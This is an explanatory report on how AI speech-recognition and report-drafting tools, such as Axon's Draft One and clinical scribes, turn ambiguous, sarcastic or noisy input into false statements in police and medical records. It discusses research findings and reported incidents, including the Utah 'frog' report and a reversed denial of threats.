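# How AI summarisation and report-drafting tools handle ambiguous or misleading input

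## How AI tools turn speech and documents into official records

Police officers, clinicians and social workers spend a good part of their working time writing records of what happened, such as police reports, clinical notes and case files, which other people then rely on. Several companies now sell software that drafts these records from recorded speech or existing documents. A person then edits and signs the draft.

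When a police officer answers a call about a fight between neighbours, a body camera records the visit. About five minutes after the officer stops the recording, Draft One, a tool from the camera maker Axon, can produce a narrative of a few hundred words in the officer's own voice. In a clinic, an AI medical scribe captures the consultation through a phone or laptop and drafts the note, often under the four headings known as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan.

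The two tools work in much the same way. Speech recognition software transcribes the sound, other software labels who said what, and a language model writes a draft from the labelled transcript, following the vendor's instructions. Each stage works only from the output of the previous one and has no access to the encounter itself, which is the central point of *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of medical scribes. A detail lost at an early stage will therefore be missing from the draft unless a person restores it.

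The input can also be text. When an officer has already filled in fields of a report in Axon's records system, Draft One adds that data to the transcript. *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (Smith, Shute and colleagues, 2025) lists automatic summaries of incident and arrest reports among the uses of such models. Written input avoids microphone problems, but any mistake in the document still reaches the language model.

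### From sound to transcript

A microphone picks up only sound. If a patient points at the left knee and says "it hurts here", the recording captures the word "here" but not the location. A normal finding is also lost if a clinician presses on an abdomen, feels nothing unusual and moves on without saying so. Kuhn lists gestures, findings that nobody speaks aloud, and the clinician's unspoken reasoning among the information lost at this stage. The microphone also picks up sound that doesn't belong in the record, such as room noise and other people's conversations.

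Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, measured how much an AI tool misses in one task when it has only the sound. Pharmacists acted out interviews about a patient's medicines and filmed them with smart glasses. The researchers then ran 100 of the recordings through the same AI model twice, once with the picture and once with the sound alone. The tool got the strength and form of the medicine right 97% of the time with the picture and 28% with sound alone. The task suits video unusually well, since the medicine packages were present in every scene and the researchers had tuned their instructions on video. Still, people have little reason to read a label aloud when they can both see it.

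Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) advises officers to describe aloud what they observe and decide, where possible and appropriate, and to repeat back what people tell them in noisy places. The reason, according to the COPS Office, the community policing branch of the US Justice Department, is that the tools it describes cannot summarise what the video shows. One drawback is that an officer who would once have written "he seemed frightened of his brother" back at the station must now say it in front of both brothers or remember to add it later.

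Speech recognition software then estimates which words best fit a stretch of sound, using both the sound and patterns from earlier data. Kuhn notes that several wordings may fit, especially when people talk fast, talk over each other or speak over noise. A plain transcript gives only one of them and doesn't mark it as a guess. It also loses tone, so a sarcastic "great" looks the same as a sincere one. Some systems try to recover part of this information. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at the research institute RTI International, describes separate components for tone, names and objects.

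Some speech recognition errors matter more than others, but the usual measure, word error rate, counts every wrong word equally. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of medical scribes in noisy conditions, argues that this gives an illusion of accuracy, because a dropped filler word does no harm while a small mistake elsewhere can lead the language model to make a serious diagnostic error.

AI drafts sometimes leave out everything one speaker said. A police captain in Oklahoma City told the COPS Office about a draft that included the victim's words but none from the other person, who, according to the draft, spoke no English. In its May 2026 guide, Axon still limits Draft One to English and asks officers to translate out loud, although it promises support for mixed English and Spanish in a product card, *Draft One*.

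To label speakers, a process engineers call diarization, software groups the stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice and assigns each voice a role. It can assign the wrong role even when it transcribes every word correctly. A clinician's question ("any chest pain?") can then appear in the note as the patient's complaint, or a father's heart attack can be recorded as the patient's own. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes a subtler error, in which the software attributes to the clinician a symptom that the patient reported. The note then presents the complaint as a clinical finding, and a later reader will probably give it more weight. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that Note Buddy, a scribe Singapore General Hospital built for its own use, identifies the speaker and language of each word before OpenAI's GPT-4o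 model writes the note. These finer labels give the model more information, but they are still estimates.

### From transcript to draft

The language model receives the transcript and a prompt, which is a set of instructions written by the vendor. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, says a machine-drafted police report has three ingredients: the transcript or notes, the prompt, and the language model. The officer can inspect the transcript or notes, but vendors treat their prompts as intellectual property. On the Just Science podcast, Adams doubted that this is acceptable for a document that can lead to someone losing their freedom.

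An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company builds a "law enforcement layer" on top of OpenAI's model, which sets out what a good report looks like, what to include and leave out, and when to ask the officer for more. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that small changes in such instructions can change the output a great deal, and that a hidden prompt could instruct the model to keep the officer's conduct looking lawful. Stanley has no evidence of such an instruction, but objects that nobody outside the company can rule it out. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) adds that the police departments using these tools cannot examine the vendors' algorithms either. If a detail is missing from a draft, a reader therefore cannot easily tell whether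 the model overlooked it or followed the vendor's instructions to leave it out.

The model then writes the draft piece by piece, each time choosing a likely next word given the transcript, the instructions and the text so far. Berghammer gives the example of a model that assigns a 51% chance to the word "blue" and so writes "blue", without showing the reader the percentage. Axon tells customers that it has turned "creativity" off to prevent speculation and embellishment. This probably means it has lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how closely the model sticks to its most likely choices. A low temperature makes drafts more consistent, but it cannot correct a misheard word in the transcript, and the most likely sentence is sometimes false.

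Before Draft One writes a report, the officer selects one or more recordings, enters the incident type, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length, from around 200 words up to 600–800. A 200-word draft about a long call will leave most of it out. The tool then analyses the transcript and suggests details worth adding, and the officer can type or dictate notes for the model to include. An agency can also let officers draft from notes alone, without a recording.

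The draft opens with the officer's name and the date and time of the recording, and by default it reads as the officer's own account ("I arrived", "I spoke to", "I observed"). Where the audio lacks a fact that the narrative needs, Draft One leaves a bracketed placeholder that begins with the word INSERT. These placeholders are useful and are the tool's most direct way of showing that information is missing, but they appear only where the model detects a gap. If it transcribes speech incorrectly without detecting a problem, the error appears in the draft instead of a placeholder.

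A report written in the officer's first-person voice may include speech that the camera's microphone caught but the officer missed. Police users told the COPS Office that they consider this a benefit. Stanley warns that an officer who had no legal ground for a search could find one afterwards in background audio that the officer never heard at the time, written up in the officer's name.

Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* that Draft One works from audio, while Code Four, a rival product, also draws details from the body-camera video. Using video could capture things that were seen but never said, though it also gives the software a second source to misinterpret.

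Medical scribes condense similarly, and Kuhn describes the distortions that result. The draft can record a symptom as present when the patient denied it, or turn a tentative remark into a firm one. If the patient gives one dose and then corrects it, the draft may keep the first. Kuhn warns that the draft's smooth clinical prose discourages close reading.

### Editing and signature

A person must then turn the draft into a record. Axon shows the transcript and recording next to the text and will not accept a report that still contains a placeholder. The officer can pass that check by filling in the placeholder or, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out, by deleting it. Departments can turn on further safeguards, such as inserting absurd sentences that the officer must find and remove. They can also choose to keep the original draft, which Draft One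 does not retain by default.

When a department creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, its members cannot view the underlying video or hear the audio by default. They can still read transcripts and, if given permission to use Draft One, generate drafts. Unless an administrator changes this setting, these officers can check a draft only against the transcript the model used to write it, so they would miss a transcription error that appears in both.

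Finally, the officer types their name under a statement. In Axon's standard wording, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report in detail, that it is "an accurate representation of my recollection", and that they are willing to testify to it. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports that Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police chiefs in 2026 that the officer, not the software, testifies. The officer therefore vouches for sentences they did not write, about things they may not have noticed. Clinicians likewise remain responsible for every note they sign.

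### What depends on the record

In a law review article on AI-assisted reports, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson gives the fullest account of how police reports are used. A report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, judges use it to decide whether to hold someone before trial, and both sides use it to bargain over a plea. They depend on it most in minor cases, where, as Stanley summarises the argument, they often have only the defendant's word to compare it with. A false sentence in a shoplifting report may therefore affect the case without anyone playing the recording.

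Ferguson also values the act of writing reports. Officers who must explain in writing why a stop or search was justified have to consider the legal limits on police power each time, and supervisors who read the reports can spot officers who do not know those limits. In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a review of Ferguson's article, Fan (2025) finds the case for officers doing their own writing compelling. Fan also highlights the observation that one department could hardly tell its AI-assisted reports from the others because officers mixed generated passages with their own. This mixing complicates any later search for errors.

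Axon's default settings exclude felonies and arrests from Draft One, but departments can lift both limits. When the COPS Office wrote about the tool in January 2025, Oklahoma City used it only for minor incidents without an arrest. Boulder, Colorado, had started with the same restriction and then extended the tool to all types of cases, including a violent domestic case and a sexual assault.

Doctors and nurses rely partly on earlier clinical notes when they treat a patient. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that when a scribe leaves something out, later clinicians cannot find it in the chart, and a routine review of the draft may not reveal the omission.

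### Kinds of error, and robustness

An omission is something important in the input that the draft leaves out. A fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the input supports. A wrong fact is something in the input that the draft reports incorrectly.

The pharmacists' interviews include an example of each type of error. In one, the tool marked a detail as missing when it was in the recording, which is an omission. In another, it wrote that a medicine was for pain when nobody had mentioned a reason for taking it, which is a fabrication. The tool also recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, which is a wrong fact. Some errors fit more than one type. One patient had a prawn allergy, but the draft recorded no known allergies. Menz and colleagues reasonably counted this as incorrect content, but it also omits the allergy, and the next reader would see an explicit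 statement that the patient has none.

The label also depends on what the checker compares the draft with. Suppose the speech recognition software gets a street name wrong and the language model copies the mistake into the draft. A checker would find the error by listening to the recording but not by reading the transcript. If the officer saw a bruise but never mentioned it, the draft leaves out part of the scene, and a checker who has only the audio would not detect the omission.

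Robustness means that the record stays correct when the input is ambiguous or misleading. Ambiguous input has more than one reasonable reading based on what the tool receives, like the patient's "here". Misleading input points to a false reading, either by accident, as when a film is playing in the next room, or by design. A tool can cope by choosing the right reading or by leaving a marked blank for the officer to fill, which asserts nothing false. A correct record does not prove that the tool is robust, because the person who signed it may have corrected a mistake. Good performance on clear speech does not prove it either. *Beyond WER* tests robustness by processing the same audio with and without realistic noise while keeping the language model's configuration fixed, so that a change in the output can be traced to the sound.

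## How idiom, double meaning and missing context become false statements

A false statement in a draft can come from a speech recognition error or from the language model misinterpreting a correct transcript. *AI Witness* (Kelley, 2025) describes a demonstration of Draft One by the police in Arvada, Colorado, in which an intern called to report a stolen car. She mentioned a vape pen she had left plugged in, which the draft called a "bank pen". She also spelled out her invented surname, M-A-R-T-I-N-E-S, but the draft had "Martinez". The officer caught both mistakes.

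"Bank pen" is almost certainly a transcription error for "vape pen". Either the transcription software or the language model could have replaced the surname with a more common spelling, and only the transcript would show which. Anyone trying to fix the tool needs to know where each error arose, because a better microphone might prevent the "vape pen" error but wouldn't help with a "yeah" that the software transcribed correctly and the language model treated as a confession.

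### Errors of hearing

Many speech recognition errors swap one word for another that sounds like it, but the software can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in the spring of 2023. The speakers were retelling fairy tales, describing pictures or talking about their lives, and some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented passages usually differed between runs, the researchers ran the recordings twice and looked for text that changed. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. In one recording, the speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added text about a "terror knife" and the killing of several people.

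The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts containing invented text as harmful, for example because they described imaginary violence or illness. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, who pause for longer, than for other speakers (1.7% against 1.2%), and in recordings with long stretches of non-speech. The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%, since the method missed any invention that came out the same both times.

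By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had reliably made it invent text still did so. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing on the same 187, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the other services, though, because it used only recordings on which Whisper had failed, and another company's model might fail on different ones.

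Later work supports this. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, three of them from Nvidia, on recordings of companies' calls with investors. Human annotators marked every transcribed word that matched nothing in the audio. All seven models invented words, on between 21% and 44% of the clips. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked clips on which the models disagreed most. The invented words were mostly small ones. "Yeah", "okay" and "thank you" appeared for every model, and "yes" for six. A stray "yeah" does little harm in an investor call, but after an officer's question it reads as an answer, and no reader will question it as they would "terror knife".

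Whisper is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran that version on audio with no speech in it. It produced words for 62% of 42 clips of quiet room noise and 97% of 600 music clips. Zolkepli's explanation is that the part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model guided by the sound. When the sound provides little information, the model relies on patterns common in text. These figures are for Whisper running on its own. Developers can reduce the problem by adding software that detects speech and discards the rest of the audio before Whisper processes it.

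Other recent models have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25% of files containing only noise, and Funasr-ASR for 29%. The recordings differ from Zolkepli's, so the percentages cannot be used to rank these models against Whisper.

Training a model to write nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli also tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had trained it on non-speech audio. It wrote words on only 17% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41% of phrases that people had spoken, against 70% for an unmodified OpenAI version. It wrote nothing on 58% of clips with repeated speech, so it could miss someone shouting "stop, stop, stop" near a body camera. Zolkepli got a better balance by training on silence together with synthetic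 recordings of the phrases that Whisper often invents. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of real phrases, but it still wrote words on 48% of real-world recordings without a voice.

Stanley cites studies in which speech recognition did much worse with Black English than with other speech, and warns that a language model may compound the mistakes when it turns the transcript into a report. Some systems use a language model to correct the transcript before drafting the report. This can add more errors than it removes unless the model has been tuned for the task, according to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the risks of language models in police work in England and Wales.

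### Errors of interpretation

Even with a perfect transcript, the language model has to work out what people meant. The exchanges below are invented, and each shows one way that correctly transcribed words can become a false statement.

A driver shows an officer his new stereo and says, "It's the bomb." A literal reading gives "The driver stated that there was a bomb in the car", when the record should say that he praised the stereo. People can misunderstand slang too. Stanley cites a suspect who told police, "give me a lawyer dog", which a court did not treat as a request for a lawyer. Calder and colleagues worry that a tool may garble or leave out local words for people, roles and illegal goods.

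Kelley asks whether AI can catch the sarcasm in "Yeah right, I killed him". Suppose a man says this when an officer asks whether he knows how his neighbour died. The transcript doesn't capture his tone, though "yeah right" is a strong clue on its own. A tool that misses the sarcasm could write, falsely, "He admitted killing his neighbour." A safe draft would quote the question and the answer, and leave the officer to add that the man was being sarcastic.

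People also say "yeah" just to show that they are listening, and EFF asks whether Draft One might treat this as agreement or a confession. An officer says, "So you picked up the drill and you walked out without paying." The man says "yeah" after the word "drill" and, when the officer finishes, "I paid at the other till." If the transcript puts overlapping speech on separate lines, his "yeah" can end up after the whole accusation. The draft then reads "He agreed that he had left without paying," although he agreed only that he had picked up the drill.

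Pronouns cause trouble because listeners often work out who is meant by looking. Suppose a witness says "Mark was shouting at Dean and then he pulled a knife" while nodding towards Dean, and the tool writes that Mark pulled a knife. The words alone don't show which man did, so the tool should write that one of them pulled a knife and leave a blank for the officer to say which. If Mark and Dean sound alike, the tool may also attribute "I threw the bottle" to the wrong man. A model may also choose "he" or "she" based on a person's job, and Calder and colleagues note that officers might not notice this when they check the statement.

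Negation can be lost in transcription or in summarising. Speech recognition may miss the end of "didn't", so that "I didn't hit him" becomes "I did hit him". Even a flawless transcript can be ambiguous. A man who says "I didn't push her because I was angry" may be denying the push, or admitting it and denying the motive. If he is denying the push, a summary that reads "He said that he pushed her, but not out of anger" records a false confession. His exact words are the only safe record until someone asks him what he meant.

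A witness says, "He had a knife," and ten minutes later, "Actually, I think it was his phone." A model that condenses half an hour of talk into 300 words may include the first remark and omit the second. The record should give both in order, since the change of mind is itself evidence. Auditors have found the same kind of error in clinical notes, which recorded a treatment as given even though the doctor had withdrawn it.

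A drafting tool can attribute background speech to someone at the scene. For example, a character on television might say, "I buried the money in the yard," while an officer takes a statement. The software may transcribe the line correctly, but the draft may then say, "A man at the address stated that he had buried money in the yard." A correct draft would leave the line out. In the best-known real case, a Utah report said that an officer had turned into a frog. Customers told IPVM, a trade publication that Stanley cites, that Draft One did worse in loud places and when radio chatter or other unrelated talk interrupted.

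Other drafts contain errors because they fill in details that nobody said. Suppose an officer shouts "Put it down!" at a boy who is holding a phone, and no one names the object. The draft could plausibly read "I ordered him to drop the weapon", which would be false. An accurate draft would say "I told him to put down" and leave a blank for the object. EFF raises the related case of an officer who says aloud that the suspect has a gun. The audio supports only a report that the officer said so, but the draft might state as fact that the suspect was armed.

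The conventions of report writing also contribute to false statements. Police narratives consist largely of short, past-tense statements of fact, and a model that has learned this style will tend to produce them. "He might have pushed her, I was at the sink" becomes "The witness stated that he pushed her," which omits both the witness's doubt and the reason for it. An accurate version is only a few words longer: "She said that he might have pushed her, but that she was at the sink."

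A model may also add details that a type of report usually contains, even when the source doesn't include them. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried out a tool called ADA that drafts witness statements, and one draft included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair". Nobody in the interview had described her. Calder and colleagues, who take the example from an evaluation of the trial, do not explain where the description came from. Witness statements often describe people, so the model may have written what usually comes next in such a statement.

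These errors can also favour the suspect. An Arvada police spokesman told Kelley that if a man under arrest threatened to kill an officer's whole family, Draft One would write that he was upset about being arrested. Calder and colleagues warn that a model's safeguards against offensive language may also remove swearing or threats from a statement. Whether the conduct was an offence can depend on the exact words.

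### Why the model writes one reading without a hedge

In the knife example, the model could have written "one of the men pulled a knife". It often doesn't, partly because at a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely word. So if there was a 10% chance that the man was Dean, the draft doesn't show it.

The percentages may also be wrong. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that the more ambiguous the next word is, the harder it is for a model to learn the right probabilities. The evidence comes from theory, artificial data and some models trained on real text. If this finding carries over to drafting tools, their estimates will be least reliable where a hedge would be most useful.

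Training probably matters too. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable answer. One example is "Who played Annie?", since a different actress played her in each of three film versions. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers just asked the question itself, the models typically answered it more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked what the user meant most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding background passages made models ask even less often. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, and so teaches models not to mention ambiguity they can recognise.

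That study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, on trivia questions rather than report writing. A report tool usually can't ask the witness what they meant, because the witness has left by the time it writes, but it can leave a blank for the officer. Telling it to flag every doubt would not fully solve the problem. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and an officer who has dismissed twenty needless flags may not read the next one.

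*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes the same tendency to commit to a single interpretation, and proposes that the model write several answers and state the interpretation behind each. In a police report, giving two versions of a sentence might help by making it harder for an officer to sign the draft without reading it.

### How the risk grows with each ambiguous phrase

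A tool that usually interprets ambiguous phrases correctly will still make a mistake if it has to interpret enough of them. Suppose it chooses the likelier reading each time, that reading is right 90% of the time, and a recording contains five ambiguous phrases, each independent of the others. The chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten phrases, it is 65%. To reduce the risk for five phrases to 5%, the tool would have to be right about 99% of the time on each.

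The assumption of independence often fails because misreadings share a cause, such as a muffled microphone, an unfamiliar dialect or a man who says "yeah" every few seconds. Errors then cluster in some drafts and are absent from others. If each phrase still fails 10% of the time, the chance that a draft contains at least one error can range from 10%, when all five phrases always fail together, to 50%, when no two ever fail in the same draft. The average is half an error per draft in every case, but the errors can affect different people. A tool may occasionally misread everyone, or it may get most people right and be wrong from start to finish about the few whose speech it handles badly.

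The sum also assumes that every phrase is equally hard to interpret and that every misreading reaches the draft. A short draft may leave the phrase out, which avoids the false statement but may omit relevant information.

### Whether current models resolve ambiguity from context

One objection is that examples like the bomb in the car are out of date. The phrase "it's the bomb" appears many times in a modern language model's training data, and the surrounding conversation shows which sense applies. If models now resolve nearly all such phrases correctly, the 90% figure is too pessimistic and the total risk is small.

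*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu et al., 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. One sentence is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which may be bad news or only a fear. The researchers asked models to spell out the possible meanings. GPT-4 did best, and human judges accepted its answers 32% of the time, compared with about 90% for the meanings that linguists had written for the dataset. The judges were not especially strict, since they accepted some answers in which a model had only added the conclusion to the sentence without explaining the ambiguity.

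Newer models are much better with idioms in their usual sense, but they can still misread a phrase that is meant literally. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine models on idioms from 18 languages and dialects. Each question put a phrase into a sentence or short dialogue and offered four possible meanings. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the correct meaning 97% of the time when the phrase was figurative, but only 35% of the time when it was literal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% and 40%.

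Models can now also make the opposite mistake and read a literal statement as an idiom. After a car crash a mother says, "When we rolled, my son hit the roof." A model with a strong bias toward figurative meanings may write that the boy lost his temper, when he actually struck the roof of the car. When Almheiri and colleagues gave models idioms with no context, GPT-5.2 and Gemini strongly favoured the figurative meaning. Mixtral, an older open model without this bias, interpreted literal uses correctly more often than the other models did.

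The test did not include English, and some of the answer options fitted the dialogues better than the sentences, which may have lowered the scores. Still, native speakers got 99% on a sample of the Russian questions, where the best commercial model got 65%. For English, researchers disagree about what earlier work found. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a study of Persian idioms and proverbs, cites an English test called DICE as showing that the best models do poorly with idioms in context, while Almheiri and colleagues cite it as showing that the models do well.

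The result of the earlier calculation depends heavily on the hardest phrase. With GPT-5.2's scores, five figurative phrases at 97% accuracy each give a 14% chance of at least one error. If one of the five is literal instead, with 35% accuracy, the chance rises to 69%. These scores come from multiple-choice tests in other languages and are not error rates for police reports. But people describing a crash or a fight mean many things literally, so a tool's average skill with idioms is a poor guide to how it will handle those statements.

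Results on sarcasm are mixed. *MuSaG* (2025), a German test, scores models by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how much of the sarcasm a model catches with how often it is right when it labels something sarcastic. A small language model scored 83 from text alone, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67 from sound alone. Much of the sarcasm is evidently detectable from the words, which is encouraging for tools that work from a transcript.

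*When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding audio affects sarcasm detection, using clips of English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. For Qwen3-Omni, the newer of the two main models, adding audio to the English clips reduced missed sarcasm by 7.5 percentage points and increased false alarms by 9.8, both measured as a share of all clips. The first figure contradicts the abstract's claim that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm. The models appear to associate sarcasm with high pitch and irregular pauses, which may well be common in frightened speech too. When the researchers altered only those two features in sincere clips, the models labelled up to 60% of them sarcastic.

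Half of the clips in the test were sarcastic, far more than in any police interview. The false alarms all came from the sincere half, so they amount to about 20% of sincere remarks. By the same reasoning, the model caught an extra 15% of sarcastic ones. If these rates held for 1,000 remarks, 50 of them sarcastic, the sound would help the model catch seven or eight more sarcastic remarks but would also lead it to flag about 190 more sincere ones as sarcastic. Reporting a sincere "I'm scared of him" as a joke is as damaging as reporting a sarcastic confession as sincere.

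The objection therefore holds for common idioms in their usual sense, but is much weaker for literal uses and tone of voice. It does not apply to missing context, because even a model that interprets language well cannot tell from the transcript which man the witness was nodding at.

### How false statements travel through a criminal case

Calder and colleagues examine how such errors could affect a criminal case. They list 15 tasks that police could give to language models and 17 risks, with 42 examples of how a case could suffer. They give no error rates because they analyse what could happen. Their analysis is useful because it shows that a false detail can distort a case in either direction. An invented addition to a witness statement may make a weak case look strong enough to charge. It may also cause a strong case to fail if the defence finds the addition and uses it to attack the witness.

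Even after the error is corrected, Calder and colleagues say the version with the invented detail should go on the schedule of unused material, where the defence can find it and suggest that the witness first told a different story. Officers' accounts of the same incident are often alike already, and a language model may make them nearly identical, which gives the defence a reason to suggest collusion. Calder and colleagues are particularly concerned about children, people with communication difficulties and those who speak English as a second language. If a tool misrepresents what they said, they can look unreliable when they say something different in court.

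The danger grows when one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. An officer might use one program to translate an interview, another to write the statement and a third to summarise the case. The words "he might have" are then several documents back, and the person reading the summary may not know that software wrote any of them. In England and Wales, 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. Those cases have no trial at which witnesses give evidence, and the court may rely on the case summary when sentencing.

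## Reported errors in police and emergency records

The "bank pen" in Arvada was a small mistake in a demonstration, and an officer corrected it. Police and journalists have described stranger and more serious errors. Two were in draft police reports, and another was in an app that publishes summaries of police radio traffic without an officer checking them first.

### The officer who turned into a frog

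*How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, published by the Utah television station FOX 13 News in December 2025, reported that an AI tool had written in a police report earlier that month that a Heber City officer turned into a frog. The article made the story widely known. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the software had picked up Disney's "The Princess and the Frog", which was playing in the background, and treated its dialogue as part of the incident. Keel said the incident taught the department how important it was to correct AI-generated reports.

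An earlier version of the frog story is set in another town. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reports that Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about the frog in late October. Sever had heard about it from a son-in-law in the West Jordan police, who had recently started using report-writing software. Sever recalled reading the report and thinking that it looked like an officer's work, until it described the officer becoming a frog and a magic book granting wishes. Sever explained that someone had "like, 'Harry Potter'" on television.

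Heber City had not begun its own trial of such software when Sever told the story in October, so the story must have come from somewhere else. On 10 November, a sergeant there was only about a week into the trial. It is much more likely that people retelling the story attributed a West Jordan draft to Heber City than that two Utah departments each received a draft mentioning a frog within a couple of months. However, Keel's remark about what "we learned" suggests that the draft was Heber City's own.

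Sever may also have misremembered the film. "The Princess and the Frog" opens with a woman reading the tale of the frog prince to two girls, and its heroine wishes on a star. A frog, a book and wishes fit that film better than "Harry Potter".

It is also unclear which product wrote the sentence. Heber City was trying both Draft One and Code Four, and FOX 13 does not say which was responsible. Sims names Draft One, as does Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*, but neither gives a source for this. Rude Vulture's *AI Used for Police Reports Hallucinates Officer’s “Transformation” Into a Frog* attributes the sentence to Code Four, and also identifies Sever as the officer who was said to have turned into a frog.

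If the draft came from West Jordan, Draft One is the better guess, because *AI revolution*, a series by another Utah broadcaster, KSL, describes West Jordan's use of AI for paperwork and then lists three departments that were "also piloting" Draft One. If the draft came from Heber City in December, Code Four becomes more plausible, since FOX 13 reports that the department started testing it that month.

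Preventing a repeat depends partly on knowing which tool made the frog error. Draft One uses only audio, so it could not have identified a television as the source of the voices. Code Four might have, since it also uses video. If Code Four made the error, then adding video is not enough to stop a tool from mixing a film with real events.

Other outlets added details. MotorBiscuit says the frog appeared in the draft from a traffic stop that Heber City staged for FOX 13's reporter, but the station described that draft as fairly normal, though it needed corrections. Sims adds that the officer editing the report caught the frog before submitting it, which is plausible, but FOX 13 does not report it. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) was more careful and repeated the station's account without naming a product.

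Two police officials have said that a film led a drafting tool to write that an officer had turned into a frog, and one of them recalls reading the draft. Their accounts are good reason to believe that this happened somewhere in Utah, probably by late October 2025. The town, the film and the product are uncertain, and so is the exact wording, because neither FOX 13 nor The Park Record reproduces the draft. Neither outlet suggests that an officer signed the report with that error still in it.

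Heber City police continued to use AI after the episode. In May 2026, Sever was still praising software that cut the time needed to write a report from an hour to about ten minutes (KPCW, *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026).

### A threat that the woman had denied

In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported a serious error by Draft One, which Fradella and White (2026) also describe in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*. Police were testing the tool on a past case involving someone with a hidden firearm. The draft stated that this person had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. An officer reviewed the body-camera footage and found that the woman had actually said there were "no threats or anything like that".

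This is a wrong fact rather than a fabrication, since the woman did talk about threats and the tool reversed her meaning. A lost "no" would explain the reversal, but probably not the whole sentence. The rest of her answer, "threats or anything like that", doesn't include "previously" or mention her life. An officer may have asked whether the person had ever threatened her life, and the tool could have combined that question with a badly transcribed answer. The language model may also have added those details itself, as may have happened with the brown hair in the Hertfordshire statement.

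A sentence like this can affect what happens to a suspect. After an arrest in Gilbert, Arizona, in November 2026, a court commissioner found no probable cause for a felony assault charge, partly because the police narrative recorded no specific threats, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. An officer had used Draft One to write that narrative. If the tool had reversed a denial in it, as it did in Australia, the commissioner might have allowed the felony charge to proceed.

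The evidence for the Australian error is better than the evidence for the frog error. The account names the product and quotes both the draft and the woman, and an officer compared the two. It still rests on that officer's description of the footage. The false threat did no harm because this was a test on a past case, but it was also easier to find because the officer was looking for mistakes. An officer writing up a new call would have heard the woman's answer a few hours earlier, but might not remember it after a long shift.

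### A killing that never happened

CrimeRadar is a phone app that lets the public listen to police radio and read automatic summaries of the calls. Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news site, reported that in November 2026 the app published a summary of a killing in the town of Gillette, stating that "radio traffic indicates a possible homicide of a man behind an apartment complex". The app gave the time as 3:18 p.m. and labelled the entry a "Fatality Report". The summary included the word "possible", but anyone who saw only the label would have thought that a death was certain.

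The next day Dan Maul, a lieutenant in the county sheriff's office, looked up what deputies had been doing there at 3:18. They had made a traffic stop and arrested a woman with an outstanding warrant, and nobody had died. Maul could not work out what might have come out as "homicide".

Poor sound may have contributed. Maul noted that police radio is hard to hear and full of codes. The news site also cites Koenecke and colleagues' finding that Whisper sometimes invented violent passages, but it gives no evidence that CrimeRadar uses Whisper. Alternatively, the app may have attached words from a different call to this address. CrimeRadar had not answered the site's questions when the article came out.

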